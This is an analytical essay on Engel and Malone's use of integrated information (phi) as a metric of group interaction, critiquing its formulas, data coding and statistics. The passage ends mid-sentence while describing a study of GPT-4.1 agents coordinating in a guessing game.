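# Engel and Malone's use of integrated information as a measure of group interaction

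## What is integrated information, and why apply it to groups?

Integrated information is a quantity that neuroscientists devised to measure how conscious a brain is. In *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction* (2018), Engel and Malone, of the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, calculated it for groups of people and computers. They computed each group's value, called "phi", from records of who was talking, editing or sending data at each moment. Four-person work groups with higher phi tended to do better across a set of tasks, and groups of Wikipedia editors with higher phi tended to produce better articles. In samples of internet traffic, phi rose over six years.

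The measure comes from integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. *An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) starts from two features of experience. A person could be having any of an enormous number of experiences at a given moment, and each experience is a single whole. For example, nobody can see the left half of a scene independently of the right half, or colours apart from shapes. So a physical system that supports consciousness should have many distinguishable states, and its parts should depend on one another.

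A photodiode and a digital camera illustrate why Tononi's theory requires both information and integration. A photodiode facing a screen can register only "light" or "dark", whereas a person who sees the screen go dark has ruled out every other picture it might have shown. The sensor of an idealised one-megapixel camera can register far more than a single photodiode, since its million photodiodes give it 2^1,000,000 possible states. But no photodiode in it affects any other. If the chip were cut into a million separate pieces, the camera would perform exactly as before, whereas a brain would not. On Tononi's account, the camera has plenty of information but integrates none of it, and consciousness corresponds to the capacity to integrate information. Φ denotes the amount of integrated information.

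Engel and Malone acknowledge that whether Φ measures consciousness is disputed, but their use of the idea doesn't depend on the answer. Importantly, they estimated Φ from recorded activity rather than calculating IIT's Φ itself.

### From entropy to phi

Information here means a reduction in uncertainty, and entropy measures how much uncertainty there is to reduce. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A fair die has log₂6, or about 2.58 bits, and a loaded die has less because its outcome is easier to predict. In general, if the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*, the entropy *H* is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

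Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another: *I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*), where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X* and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. Two coins glued together so that they always land the same way up share 1 bit, while two coins tossed separately share none.

Phi applies this to a single system at two moments. The version that Engel and Malone used for their work groups is "empirical phi", from Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*:

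$$\Phi_E = I(X_{t-\tau};\,X_t)\;-\;\sum_{k=1}^{2} I(M^k_{t-\tau};\,M^k_t)$$

*X* is the state of the whole group, for instance who is speaking and who is silent, and τ is a time delay. *M*¹ and *M*² are two parts that together make up the group (a "bipartition"). The first term is how much information the group's past gives about its present. The second term adds up how much information each part's past gives about its own present. The difference is the predictive information that the whole has and the parts, taken separately, lack.

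Researchers needed a new formula because IIT's Φ requires knowing how a system would behave from every possible state. Calculating the 2004 version would mean forcing one part of the system through all its possible patterns, observing how the rest responds, and repeating this for one part after another, which is rarely feasible outside a simulation. A later version, in Balduzzi and Tononi's *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2008), starts the system from a hypothetical past in which all states are equally likely. As Barrett and Seth point out, that works only for systems with a limited set of separate states, where the next state depends only on the present one. Few biological systems meet these conditions.

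Barrett and Seth's fix was to replace the hypothetical past states with the states the system actually visited, weighted by how often it visited them. A recording is then enough to calculate the measure, provided that it is long enough and its statistics do not change over time.

The tradeoff is that empirical phi describes what a system has done, while IIT's Φ is largely about what it could do. For example, a committee member who could have interrupted at any point but stayed silent throughout adds nothing to empirical phi, because a person who never changes state has zero entropy. The unused ability to interrupt could still count toward IIT's Φ.

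### A group of two

The formula is easiest to see at work in the smallest possible group. Suppose Ann and Ben are each either "on" (talking) or "off" (silent), and that all four combinations are equally likely to begin with. With two people there is only one way to divide the group, so the choice of parts takes care of itself. Here are three rules they might follow, with the results in bits:

| Rule for the next moment | Whole | Parts | Phi |
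|---|---|---|---|
| Each flips a coin afresh | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| Each repeats their own last state | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 |
| Each copies the other's last state | 2 | 0 + 0 | 2 |

With coin flips, the past gives no information about the present, so there is nothing to integrate. When each person repeats themselves, the pair is perfectly predictable, but so is each person alone, so the subtraction leaves zero, as with the camera. Under the copying rule, the pair is just as predictable, but Ann's past now predicts Ben's present and gives no information about her own. All 2 bits can therefore be found only by watching both people. Balduzzi and Tononi use the same mutually copying pair and also find that it generates 2 bits.

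Empirical phi is not strictly defined for a system with no randomness, and the example works only because the equally likely starting states add some. If one real pair of perfect copiers starts with Ann on and Ben off, they swap states forever. Each person's own past then predicts their own present. The whole carries 1 bit and each part carries 1 bit, so phi is −1. Occasional copying errors solve this problem. If each person copies the other correctly nine times out of ten, the pair visits all four combinations equally often, and phi is about 1.06 bits with no special assumption about the start.

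With more than two people, there are several ways to divide the group into two parts (seven for four people), and the choice can greatly change phi. In a group of two couples where each person copies their partner and ignores the other couple, the whole carries 4 bits of information. If the division falls between the couples, each part carries 2 bits and phi is 0, which is surely right because the couples don't interact. If each part instead contains one member of each couple, the parts carry no information and phi is 4. Balduzzi and Tononi work through the same case to show why the system must be divided at its weakest link.

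That cut is the "minimum information bipartition", the division across which the parts are most independent, after a correction for their size. A part containing almost everybody predicts almost as much as the whole group does, so without the correction the cut would nearly always separate one individual from the rest, and phi would be trivially small. Barrett and Seth therefore apply the correction when choosing the cut, then report the uncorrected value for that cut.

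Engel and Malone acknowledge that phi can shift abruptly depending on which cut is selected. In one of their eight-element test networks, two cuts were nearly tied, and repeated simulations of the same network gave values clustered around 0.127 or 0.097, depending on the cut selected. They take this as a reason to doubt that any particular value of phi is a physical quantity like mass.

### From brains to groups

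Phi can be calculated for any system, whether its parts are neurons or committee members, if one can record which parts are active at successive moments. But Engel and Malone also needed a reason to expect a committee's phi to mean something.

Engel and Malone apply the measure to groups because older theories of how people work together also involve differentiation and integration. Adam Smith observed that economies are often more productive when people specialise in different kinds of work and the market's "invisible hand" then brings their efforts together. In 1967, Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch made a similar point about large organisations, which divide into specialised units and then have to integrate them to reach their overall goals. Engineers do something comparable when they break a design problem into subproblems and combine the solutions.

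Engel and Malone illustrate the measure with the car industry. In the early twentieth century, hundreds of small companies each built a few cars by hand. If they used different parts and suppliers, the industry as a whole could be in many different states. If they all relied on the same suppliers, a shortage would affect them together, and there would be fewer possible states. But the companies operated more or less independently, so an observer could explain almost everything by looking at each one separately, and integrated information for the industry would be low. It would be high if everyone worked in one large company with engineering, manufacturing and sales departments. The departments do different things, and a long delay in engineering a new car holds up the other two, so much of what happens in any department can be explained only by looking at the others as well.

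The parallel is suggestive but looser than it looks. Smith's workers are differentiated because they do different *kinds* of work. In the formula, differentiation depends on how many combinations of states occur, and Ann and Ben reach the maximum for two people while both doing exactly the same thing. Engel and Malone's basic notation for the car industry records only whether each part of a company is active, though they mention that a more detailed version could have a separate entry for each type of activity. They claim only that it is reasonable to look for a correlation with performance, not that more differentiation and integration always improve it.

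They could also point to simulations. In *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* (2011), Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues evolved simple artificial creatures, called animats, with brains of twelve on/off elements. The animats had to get through a maze of walls, each with one door. A signal inside each door showed the direction of the next, but it vanished as soon as the animat stepped out, so a good navigator had to remember it. The researchers ran the simulation 64 times, for 50,000 generations each, and compared the animats' fitness with several measures of their brain activity. The best predictor of fitness was a measure of integrated information built almost exactly like empirical phi. Its rank correlation with fitness was 0.937, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly.

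That is a very strong relationship, but it seems to depend a good deal on the task. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) had animats catch or avoid falling blocks, and calculated a later version of IIT's Φ. In the easiest of four tasks, 13 of 50 lineages ended with perfect scores, and 7 of those 13 had a Φ of zero, so brains made of separate modules could do the task just as well. In the hardest task, which required the most memory, all eight lineages that scored above 90% had integrated brains. The average correlation between Φ and fitness within a lineage was 0.11 in the easiest task and 0.50 in the hardest.

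So integration helps when the task requires it and the brain has few elements. If something similar holds for groups, we would expect phi to correlate with performance on some tasks and not on others. It may not hold, because these simulations measured integration within single animats. An animat's elements evolve together through selection on the fitness of the whole animat, whereas groups of people form in other ways.

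### The collective intelligence factor

Testing whether phi correlates with performance requires a measure of performance that isn't tied to a single task. For their work groups, Engel and Malone used the collective intelligence factor, which Malone had helped introduce eight years earlier.

The idea is modelled on intelligence testing. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a single statistical factor called general intelligence, or *g*. According to *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014), the first factor in a set of individual tests typically explains 30–50% of the variation in scores. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern among groups. According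 to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the paper, they studied 40 groups of three, who worked for up to five hours on puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming, and then 152 groups of two to five.

Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and a single factor explained 43% of the variation. A group's score on this factor is in effect a weighted average of its results on all the tasks, with the weights chosen to best predict those results. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) report in *High-performing teams* that the factor correlated at 0.52 with performance on a further, more complex task, but only at 0.15 with the average IQ of a group's members and 0.19 with the highest. They also report that it was higher in groups whose members took more equal turns at speaking, scored better on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and included more women.

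Engel and Malone calculated phi from records of who communicated when, so a correlation between phi and collective intelligence might partly reflect the turn-taking finding that groups do better when everyone talks. They list members' relative participation among the things that future work should compare with phi.

Researchers also disagree about whether there is a single factor. A meta-analysis of 22 studies, covering 1,356 groups, supported one that explained 44% of the variation. Rowe and colleagues object that it included only work by the original researchers and their collaborators, and left out published studies that mostly disagree. In their own experiment, with 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted better than one, though that sample is much smaller than the meta-analysis's. Even if they are right, the score that Engel and Malone used would still be a sensible average of how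 well a group did on its tasks, but it would be less safe to read it as a general ability that the group carries from one task to the next.

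## How did Engel and Malone calculate phi, and what did their three studies find?

To calculate phi from a recording, researchers have to decide what counts as being "on", how long a time step lasts and how far back to look. Engel and Malone made these choices differently in each of their three studies, and they used one formula for the work groups and another for Wikipedia and the internet. So phi values can't meaningfully be compared across the studies, for example between a work group and an article's editors.

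### Work groups

The first study reused data from *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, a 2014 experiment on whether the collective intelligence factor also appears in groups that work online. The researchers recruited 272 people in the Boston area and randomly assigned them to 68 groups of four. Every member had a laptop, and each group spent 64 minutes on tasks lasting 2 to 10 minutes each, such as solving a Sudoku, remembering details of a video or copying a long text into a shared document. In 32 groups, the members sat around a small table and could talk freely. In the other 36, they sat scattered around a large room, did not know who their teammates were, and could communicate only by text chat.

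Each person at a table had their own microphone. Software cut the four recordings into steps of 200 milliseconds and marked a person as "on" whenever their volume passed a threshold. The researchers had tuned this threshold to match human observers' judgements of who was speaking. The software then removed faint copies of other people's voices and joined stretches of speech by the same person that were 400 milliseconds or less apart. A full session comes to about 19,000 steps, which is plenty for four people because they have only 16 possible combined states.

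For the chat groups, each line of text was one time step, with its writer "on" and the other three members "off". A reply after two seconds was therefore coded the same as a reply after two minutes. Neither coding recorded what people said.

For chat, Engel and Malone used a time delay of one line because they expected each comment to influence the next. For speech, they expected people to need a few seconds to hear and respond. They calculated average phi at a range of delays, found a clear peak at around 2 seconds, and used that delay.

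Simulations by Barrett and Seth give some support for choosing the delay at which phi peaks. Phi peaked at a delay of one step in two networks where each state depended only on the previous one, and at two steps in a system that depended on its last three states. Engel and Malone didn't use the groups' performance to choose the delay, so the choice shouldn't have inflated the correlation between phi and performance. However, they report that correlation only for the 2-second delay, so it's unclear how much it depends on the choice.

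Because the two codings produce such different numbers, Engel and Malone standardised phi within each condition before pooling the groups. Phi correlated with collective intelligence at *r* = 0.370 (*p* = 0.003), so it accounts for about 14% of the variation in collective intelligence. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.57, so the true relationship could range from weak to fairly strong.

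The journal article gives only the pooled correlation, but Engel and Malone's 2017 preprint also gives correlations of 0.401 for face-to-face groups (*p* = 0.047) and 0.352 for online groups (*p* = 0.035). The similar results are reassuring because the two codings were so different, though neither result would be very convincing alone. A regression also found no significant difference between the conditions in how phi related to performance, but with so few groups, it could easily have missed one.

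This analysis includes only 61 of the 68 groups, and the article doesn't explain why seven are missing. The *p*-values in the preprint fit a sample of 25 face-to-face groups and all 36 online groups, so the missing groups were probably all face-to-face. The 2014 study's own regressions for face-to-face groups also fit a sample of about 25. Perhaps some of the audio recordings were unusable.

The result depends quite heavily on one group, which had both very low phi and very low collective intelligence. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.290 (*p* = 0.025), and phi accounts for about 8% of the variation. Engel and Malone kept the group because it was a borderline outlier. Under their labelling rule, it is an outlier at the recommended setting of 2.2 but not at 2.23, a difference they consider to be within rounding error. Keeping it was reasonable, but the size of the change shows that 61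 groups give only an imprecise estimate of the relationship.

Another problem is that empirical phi requires stable statistics, but these groups switched tasks every few minutes, and people presumably talk less while copying out a text than while brainstorming. Engel and Malone assumed stability in all three studies but did not test it. They argue that a correlation between phi and performance is interesting even if changes in the statistics caused part of it. This seems right if the aim is to predict performance, but the argument is weaker if phi is supposed to show how much the members respond to one another.

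### Wikipedia editors

The second study used Wikipedia's list of 1,000 "vital articles". Engel and Malone dropped the front page, which had about ten times as many edits as any other entry, and analysed the remaining 999. Wikipedia's community grades articles, and the study used the grades C, B, GA ("Good Article"), A and FA ("Featured Article"), from lowest to highest. Whenever an article's grade changed, Engel and Malone took the edits from the previous 30, 60 and 90 days and treated everyone who had edited in each window as a group. As with chat, each edit was one time step, with its author on and everyone else off.

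Many of these groups are too large for empirical phi. The more members a group has, the more data it takes to estimate the entropies in the formula. The number of ways to split a group in two also grows exponentially, from 7 for four people to 8,191 for fourteen and over 33 million for twenty-six. Articles that reached featured article status had an average of twenty-six editors in the 60 days before they did.

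To deal with the shortage of data, they switched to Barrett and Seth's "auto-regressive phi":

$$\Phi_{AR} = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\det\Sigma(X)}{\det\Sigma(E^X)}\;-\;\sum_{k}\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\det\Sigma(M^k)}{\det\Sigma(E^{M^k})}$$

Σ(*X*) is the covariance matrix of the group's activity, a table of how much each editor's activity varies and how it varies together with everyone else's. The determinant, det, reduces this table to a single number, a kind of overall variance. A linear regression predicts the group's state at one moment from its state at another, and *E^X* is the prediction error. If the prediction is good, the errors vary much less than the activity itself, and the first term is large. The second term makes the same comparison for each part *M^k*, using only that part's own activity, and the subtraction works as it does in empirical phi.

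Barrett and Seth showed that the two versions of phi are exactly equal if the activity follows a normal distribution. They also tried a skewed distribution in nine simulated networks and got nearly the same values. But editors' activity is very different from both cases, because an editor is either on or off, and nearly always off. Each of Barrett and Seth's simulations had eight elements and at least 3,000 data points. By contrast, the average 60-day window before a C grade had about 45 edits by nine editors, according to Engel and Malone's preprint, and a few windows had only three or four edits.

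The number of possible cuts grows rapidly with the number of editors, so Engel and Malone borrowed a shortcut from the animat research. This "atomic" partition treats every editor as a separate part, which leaves only one way to divide the group. They checked it on every edit history with up to 14 editors, where trying all the cuts was still feasible. Atomic phi was higher than the full version, but the two correlated at 0.83, which is a decent match. The check doesn't cover the larger groups that made the shortcut necessary.

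The shortcut also doesn't search for the group's weakest link, so it gives the two couples in the earlier example a phi of 4 bits rather than 0. An article with several pairs of editors working on unrelated sections could get a high score for the same reason.

In 19.5% of cases, the calculation failed or gave a value below zero or above the number of editors, which is impossible under the original definition of atomic phi. Engel and Malone then dropped the 5% of editors whose activity varied least and tried again, doing this 2.27 times on average. They argue that such editors have almost no entropy and so hardly affect phi. This is plausible, but on Wikipedia these will mostly be people who made only one or two edits, so the procedure shifts the measurement towards an article's regular editors.

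Phi tended to be higher for better articles, but the relationship is weak. In pairwise tests, groups that reached A or FA had higher phi than those that reached GA or B, which in turn had higher phi than those that reached C. The preprint gives rank correlations of 0.07, 0.11 and 0.13 for the 30-, 60- and 90-day windows, which Engel and Malone left out of the journal article. With correlations this small, if two windows ended in different grades, the one with the better grade will have the higher phi less than 60% of the time.

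Better articles also attract more editors and more edits, so the obvious worry is that phi just reflects how busy an article is. Engel and Malone therefore predicted phi from the number of editors, the number of edits per editor and the grade. The preprint prints the full regression, which the journal moved to a supplement:

| | Difference in phi | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional editor | +0.012 | < 0.001 |
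| Each additional edit per editor | −0.123 | < 0.001 |
| B rather than C | +0.604 | 0.012 |
| GA rather than C | +0.345 | 0.267 |
| A rather than C | +1.291 | 0.0003 |
| FA rather than C | +0.370 | 0.328 |

The journal article reports that grade is still significantly related to phi once the other two factors are in the model (overall test, *F* = 3.68, *p* = 0.005). However, this test would give the same result if the grades were in a different order. In the table, phi goes up, down, up and down again from one grade to the next, and it does not differ significantly between groups that produced the best articles and those that produced C articles.

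Engel and Malone say they did not expect grades that hardly differ from one another to each be significant. If FA is much like A, and GA much like B, some of the four might not be significant. But the table compares every grade with C, and FA was in the top tier before the controls, so its similarity to A doesn't explain why it would look like C. It seems more likely that much of the raw difference between FA and C came from the number of editors and edits.

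The sample is also smaller than it looks. The 60-day analysis has 1,454 windows from at most 999 articles, so some articles must appear more than once. The regression's reported fit implies roughly 2,850 data points, but even the 90-day analysis has only 1,618. If the regression pooled windows of different lengths, it counted many of the same edits two or three times, and the *p*-values are too low.

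The results also call for caution because a regression with many predictors and little data fits chance patterns. With nine editors, the whole-group regression has 81 coefficients to fit, while the nine separate regressions have 9 in total. Chance patterns therefore inflate the first term of the formula more than the second and push phi up, especially when there are many editors who each make few edits. In the first two rows of the table, phi does rise with the number of editors and fall with the number of edits per editor. Short recordings alone could produce this pattern, though larger and less repetitive groups may really be more integrated.

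### Computers on the internet

The third study has no measure of performance. Engel and Malone assumed that the internet was becoming more differentiated and integrated, and checked whether phi reflected this.

Engel and Malone used recordings from the Cooperative Association for Internet Data Analysis, which monitored a major link between San Jose and Los Angeles and saved an hour of traffic each month. They calculated the six-year trend from twelve minutes of this traffic, one from each of twelve dates roughly six months apart, from August 2008 to March 2014. They took the fourth minute of each hour to avoid programs that start automatically on the hour.

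The calculation became unstable at around 200 machines, and even a single minute of traffic involved hundreds of thousands. Engel and Malone therefore drew samples of 100 machines, repeated this 100 times for each date and averaged the results. Three of their four sampling methods followed the traffic between machines. A "random walk" moves from each machine to one that it sent data to, and sometimes returns to the start. "Forest fire" spreads from each machine to a few of its contacts at a time, and "breadth first" takes in all of them. Engel and Malone favoured the first two because an earlier comparison had found that they best preserved the structure of large networks. The fourth method picked machines at random, whether or not they had been in contact with each other.

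Engel and Malone counted a machine as "on" if it sent any data during a time step. With the delay fixed at one step, average phi was highest for steps of 100 milliseconds, so they used that length. They point out that a signal typically takes about 200 milliseconds to make a round trip across the internet, or 100 each way, which suggests that phi reflected real exchanges between machines.

Phi rose over time with all three methods that followed the traffic, but not with random sampling. The middle column below gives the slopes. The last column is from a check in which they used only the first 10 million packets of each minute (a packet is the small unit in which the internet carries data), because the amount of traffic varied from date to date. Those slopes are in Engel and Malone's preprint:

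| Sampling method | Slope, whole minute | Slope, first 10 million packets |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.68 | 3.49 |
| Forest fire | 1.68 | 3.03 |
| Breadth first | 1.72 | 3.85 |
| Random machines | −0.26 (not significant) | 7.33 |

Engel and Malone weren't surprised that random sampling showed no trend in the main analysis, since 100 machines picked from several hundred thousand will rarely be in contact. But in the check, random sampling had the steepest slope of the four methods. They count the check as support because phi rises under all four. However, the steep slope is hard to reconcile with their explanation of the first result, because samples with too little interaction to show a trend shouldn't show the largest one.

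Chance patterns may be part of the explanation here too. A minute contains only 600 steps of 100 milliseconds, and the regression for 100 machines has 10,000 coefficients. Ten million packets covered nearly the whole minute in August 2008 but only about half of it, or around 300 steps, in September 2013, when traffic was twice as heavy. Chance can inflate phi more when the recording is shorter.

The size of the trend also depends on the settings. Engel and Malone describe the results for larger samples and other step sizes as similar, and the slope is positive and significant every time. But with the random walk, it falls from about 1.7 for 100 machines to 0.45 for 150 and 0.65 for 200. It is 0.82 with steps of 50 milliseconds instead of 100, and 1.33 with steps of 150. The results seem to show that phi rose in these recordings, but not how fast it rose.

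Calculations failed far more often than in the Wikipedia study, with 67% initially giving no value or an impossible one. Dropping the least variable machines solved this after 2.12 rounds on average, which removed about a tenth of the sample. Engel and Malone again justify this by saying that these machines contribute little to phi, but here the procedure affects most of the data.

The *p*-values for the main trend are below 10⁻⁸. Values that low would be hard to get from twelve averaged points, so the regression probably treated the 100 samples from each date as separate observations. But each date's samples all come from the same minute, so they can't be used to estimate how much phi would have varied a minute or a day later. One of the twelve dates, 21 March 2013, was also unusual. According to CAIDA, the association that made the recordings, the link carried about 125,000 new streams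 of data per second in one direction that day, compared with about 12,000 in each of the previous two months.

The most serious difficulty is a drop in phi between September 2011 and March 2012. Engel and Malone attribute it to a hardware upgrade at the recording site. They added a variable to their model showing whether each date came before or after the change, estimated the size of the drop, and raised the later values to compensate. The rising trend they report is in these corrected values.

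CAIDA attributes the change to an increase in the number of parallel links between the two cities, from four to six. The monitor tapped only one of them, so it recorded a smaller share of the traffic. Between the dates on either side of the change, the load on that link fell from 35.4% to 21.3% of capacity in one direction and from 26.9% to 13.2% in the other. According to CAIDA's *Passive Monitor* page, the provider split traffic between its links stream by stream, so two machines could also be exchanging data over a link that nobody was recording.

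Phi fell that winter because the monitor was capturing less of the internet's traffic, presumably not because the internet itself had become less integrated. Correcting for the drop makes sense, but a single before-and-after variable can only remove a sudden, one-off change. Traffic on the tapped link also grew from 10.4 to 20.1 million packets a minute in the years before the change, and from 11.2 to 18.8 million in the years after it. If phi falls when the monitor captures less traffic, it may well rise when the monitor captures more, even if the machines are not responding to one another more than before.

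## Does the formula capture collaboration, and do later measures do better?

Suppose Ann and Ben always talk at the same time and fall silent at the same time, in long stretches. Their joint past gives about 1 bit of information about their joint present. But Ann's own past also gives 1 bit about her present, and Ben's gives 1 bit about his, so phi is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. The formula subtracts the same bit twice because Ann and Ben each carry it. Information that several parts each carry on their own is called "redundancy". Redundancy also explains why the pair who swapped states forever had a phi of −1, since anyone watching Ann could tell what Ben was doing.

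Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective*, prove that phi is negative for any two identical parts. They argue that integrated information should never fall below zero, because the parts can't generate more information than the whole. In their simulation of two connected units, phi turned negative once the random disturbances reaching the units had a correlation above about 0.2. Barrett and Seth had missed the problem because they kept these disturbances uncorrelated in their simulations. Phi was also negative at short time delays in recordings from the brain of an awake monkey.

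Work groups also face shared disturbances. In Engel and Malone's study, the members of each group started each new task together, so all four may often have gone quiet at once to read the instructions. That would add redundancy and lower phi, regardless of how much the members were helping one another.

*Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) compared fifteen measures. Barrett and Seth's was the only one that could be negative, and one of only two that could differ from zero when the parts had no effect on each other. Engel and Malone cite both papers and acknowledge that their versions of phi have limitations as estimates of the original quantity, but they argue that phi still measures differentiation and integration.

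### When only one person can be active

The problem is worse for the groups that communicated by chat. Engel and Malone don't discuss this, but it follows from their published coding, in which exactly one member is "on" at each step. In a group of four, the states of any three members therefore determine the state of the fourth. If Ann, Ben and Cat are all off, Dan must be on, and if one of them is on, Dan must be off.

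If we cut the group into Dan and the other three, the three-person part predicts exactly as much as the whole group does, so those two terms cancel. The result is minus the information that Dan's past gives about his present, so it can't be above zero. Phi comes from the cut with the lowest value after the correction for size, and that correction can't turn a negative number into a positive one. Phi for a chat group therefore can't be above zero, however well its members work together.

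| Who writes the next line | Phi in bits |
|---|---|
| Anyone, at random | 0 |
| The same person every time | 0 |
| Each member in strict rotation | −0.12 |
| Usually the last writer, in long runs, with equal shares overall | about −0.81 |

In the strict rotation, the whole group's past gives 2 bits about who writes next. If the cut divides the group into two pairs, each pair carries 1 bit and phi is 0. If the cut separates one person, that person's own past carries 0.12 bits, so phi is −0.12. Perfect turn-taking therefore scores lower than a random sequence of writers or a monologue, which is surely the wrong way round for a measure of collaboration.

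Yet phi did correlate with collective intelligence in the online groups. If Engel and Malone calculated phi as described, a higher score mostly means that members' activity was less predictable from their own last move. Perhaps groups did better when nobody wrote several lines in a row. Or phi may partly reflect how much a group wrote. Short recordings make people look more predictable than they are, which would push phi further below zero in groups that wrote little.

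Engel and Malone standardise the scores within each condition and don't report the original values, so readers can't tell whether any were negative. In their 2017 preprint, they describe negative values in the Wikipedia study as "theoretically impossible", but they don't explain in either version how they treated negative values in the chat groups. They may have taken a step they don't describe. The raw scores or the code would settle the matter.

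The Wikipedia study used the same coding, which causes a different problem for auto-regressive phi. The editors' states always add up to 1, so the last editor's state follows from the others. The covariance matrix therefore has a determinant of exactly zero, as does the matrix of prediction errors, and the first term of the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Removing an editor solves this, because at some steps none of the remaining editors is on. But Engel and Malone report removing editors in only about a fifth of cases. In the rest, the software presumably returned a number because of rounding errors or some undocumented step. The match between atomic phi and the full version is little reassurance, since both contain this term.

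The face-to-face groups do not have this problem because their members could all be silent or talk at the same time. Redundancy can still lower their phi, but the coding does not prevent it from being positive. The clearest evidence that phi goes with better performance in people is therefore the barely significant correlation in about 25 face-to-face groups, which is quite weak evidence.

### Simpler explanations

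Even where phi works as intended, Engel and Malone acknowledge that something simpler might predict performance just as well. They leave it to future research to compare phi with the quantities used to calculate it, other measures of complexity, members' effort and ability, and the structure of the group's communication network.

However, some of the relevant numbers for these groups were already available in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, which gives correlations between collective intelligence and several simpler measures. The table below sets these beside the preprint's figures for phi. "Amount" is the total time anyone spent speaking, or the number of words in the chat. "Unevenness" is how much the members' shares of that amount differed.

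| Correlation with collective intelligence | Face-to-face | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Amount of communication | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Unevenness of communication | −0.30 | −0.41 |
| Average score on the eyes test | 0.53 | 0.55 |

With so few groups, the gap between 0.40 and 0.52 could easily be chance. But a word count is far easier to calculate than phi, and it did at least as well. A regression on the eyes test, the amount of communication and its unevenness explained 41% of the variation in collective intelligence face-to-face and 42% online. Engel and Malone don't report whether phi would add anything to these three measures.

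Some overlap seems likely, since a group in which everybody talks a fair amount has more entropy and so can have a higher phi.

The simpler measures aren't dependable either. In *Speaking out of turn*, Tomprou, Kim and colleagues (2021) gave a test of collective intelligence to 99 pairs who worked in separate rooms over an audio or video link. Pairs who talked more did slightly worse (*r* = −0.24), and unequal turn-taking was not significantly correlated with scores (*r* = −0.13). Perhaps talking takes more time away from the work when there are only two people and six short tasks. A predictor that works in one set of groups may fail in another, and phi's correlation with collective intelligence comes from a single set.

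Tomprou and colleagues also found that pairs did better when their pitch and voice quality changed in similar ways (*r* = 0.29). This is a problem for phi as a measure of collaboration, because two people who change together carry much of the same information, and the formula subtracts that shared information.

The members' abilities are another possible explanation. Rowe and colleagues cite research by Bates and Gupta in which the members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. If that is right, able people might both score well and interact in ways that raise phi. Woolley and colleagues found a much weaker link, but *Interaction among participants in a collective intelligence experiment* reports that critics who did their own meta-analysis questioned some of the results on the collective factor. The factor also predicts some tasks better than others. *A recipe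 for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* reports that its correlation with a later task was 0.52 for computerised checkers but only 0.28 for architectural design. So it's unclear how far phi's correlation with this score would carry over to a group's real work.

### Separating redundancy from synergy

Later researchers have tried to measure redundancy separately. The opposite of redundancy is "synergy", information available only from several parts taken together. For example, someone watching only Ann or only Ben can't tell whether the two are doing the same thing.

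Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025), including Barrett and Seth, built a framework around this distinction in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*. In a system of two people, information can be in each of them, in Ann only, in Ben only, or only in the two together. The same four options apply a moment later, so information can pass from the past to the present in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. Phi adds up the information that passes in ways involving synergy or a transfer from one person to the other, then subtracts the information that is redundant at both times.

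Very different groups can therefore have the same phi. Mediano and colleagues give three examples, which in terms of Ann and Ben are:

- Ben copies Ann's last state, while Ann flips a coin.
- Ann talks if exactly one of them was talking a moment ago, while Ben flips a coin.
- If their states matched a moment ago, they match again, and if they differed, they differ again. Everything else is random.

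Phi is 1 bit in both cases. But under the copying rule, information just moves from Ann to Ben. Under the matching rule, nobody could predict what either person will do next, and only a relationship between the two lasts.

Mediano and colleagues also propose a corrected phi, which adds the redundancy back. They estimate the redundancy as the smallest amount of information that either part's past gives about either part's present. For Ann and Ben moving in lockstep, that amount is 1 bit, so the corrected score is −1 + 1 = 0. This seems right, because neither adds any information to what the other gives.

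The correction can reverse a conclusion. Mediano and colleagues simulated activity across the whole human brain and varied how strongly its regions influenced one another. The original phi became sharply negative, while the corrected version peaked, near the setting at which the model best matches recordings from awake people.

But a better formula alone can't fix the problem with the chat data. If exactly one person is on at each step, the corrected score is always zero for a cut that separates one person from the other three. The strict rotation would score 1 bit across an even split, but a search for the weakest link would still return zero. Researchers would also have to change the coding, for instance by using steps of a few seconds so that silence can count as a state.

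The framework also requires researchers to choose a definition of redundancy, because it gives only 15 equations for 16 unknowns. Several competing definitions rest on incompatible principles. Mediano and colleagues repeated their analyses with a second definition and got similar results, but the choice could still matter for other data. Oizumi and colleagues avoid this choice by measuring how much worse one could reconstruct a system's past from its present if one wrongly treated the parts as independent. This measure is never negative, and it is zero for identical parts.

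### Fish schools and teams of AI agents

Researchers have since applied these ideas to other groups, such as fish schools. *Finding continuity and discontinuity in fish schools via integrated information theory* points out that observers can see what the fish do but not the interactions behind their behavior.

The closest successor to Engel and Malone's first study uses language models instead of people. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had teams of ten agents, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, play a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know the size of their team, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target. They need to adjust by different amounts, so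 teams do better when their agents take on different roles.

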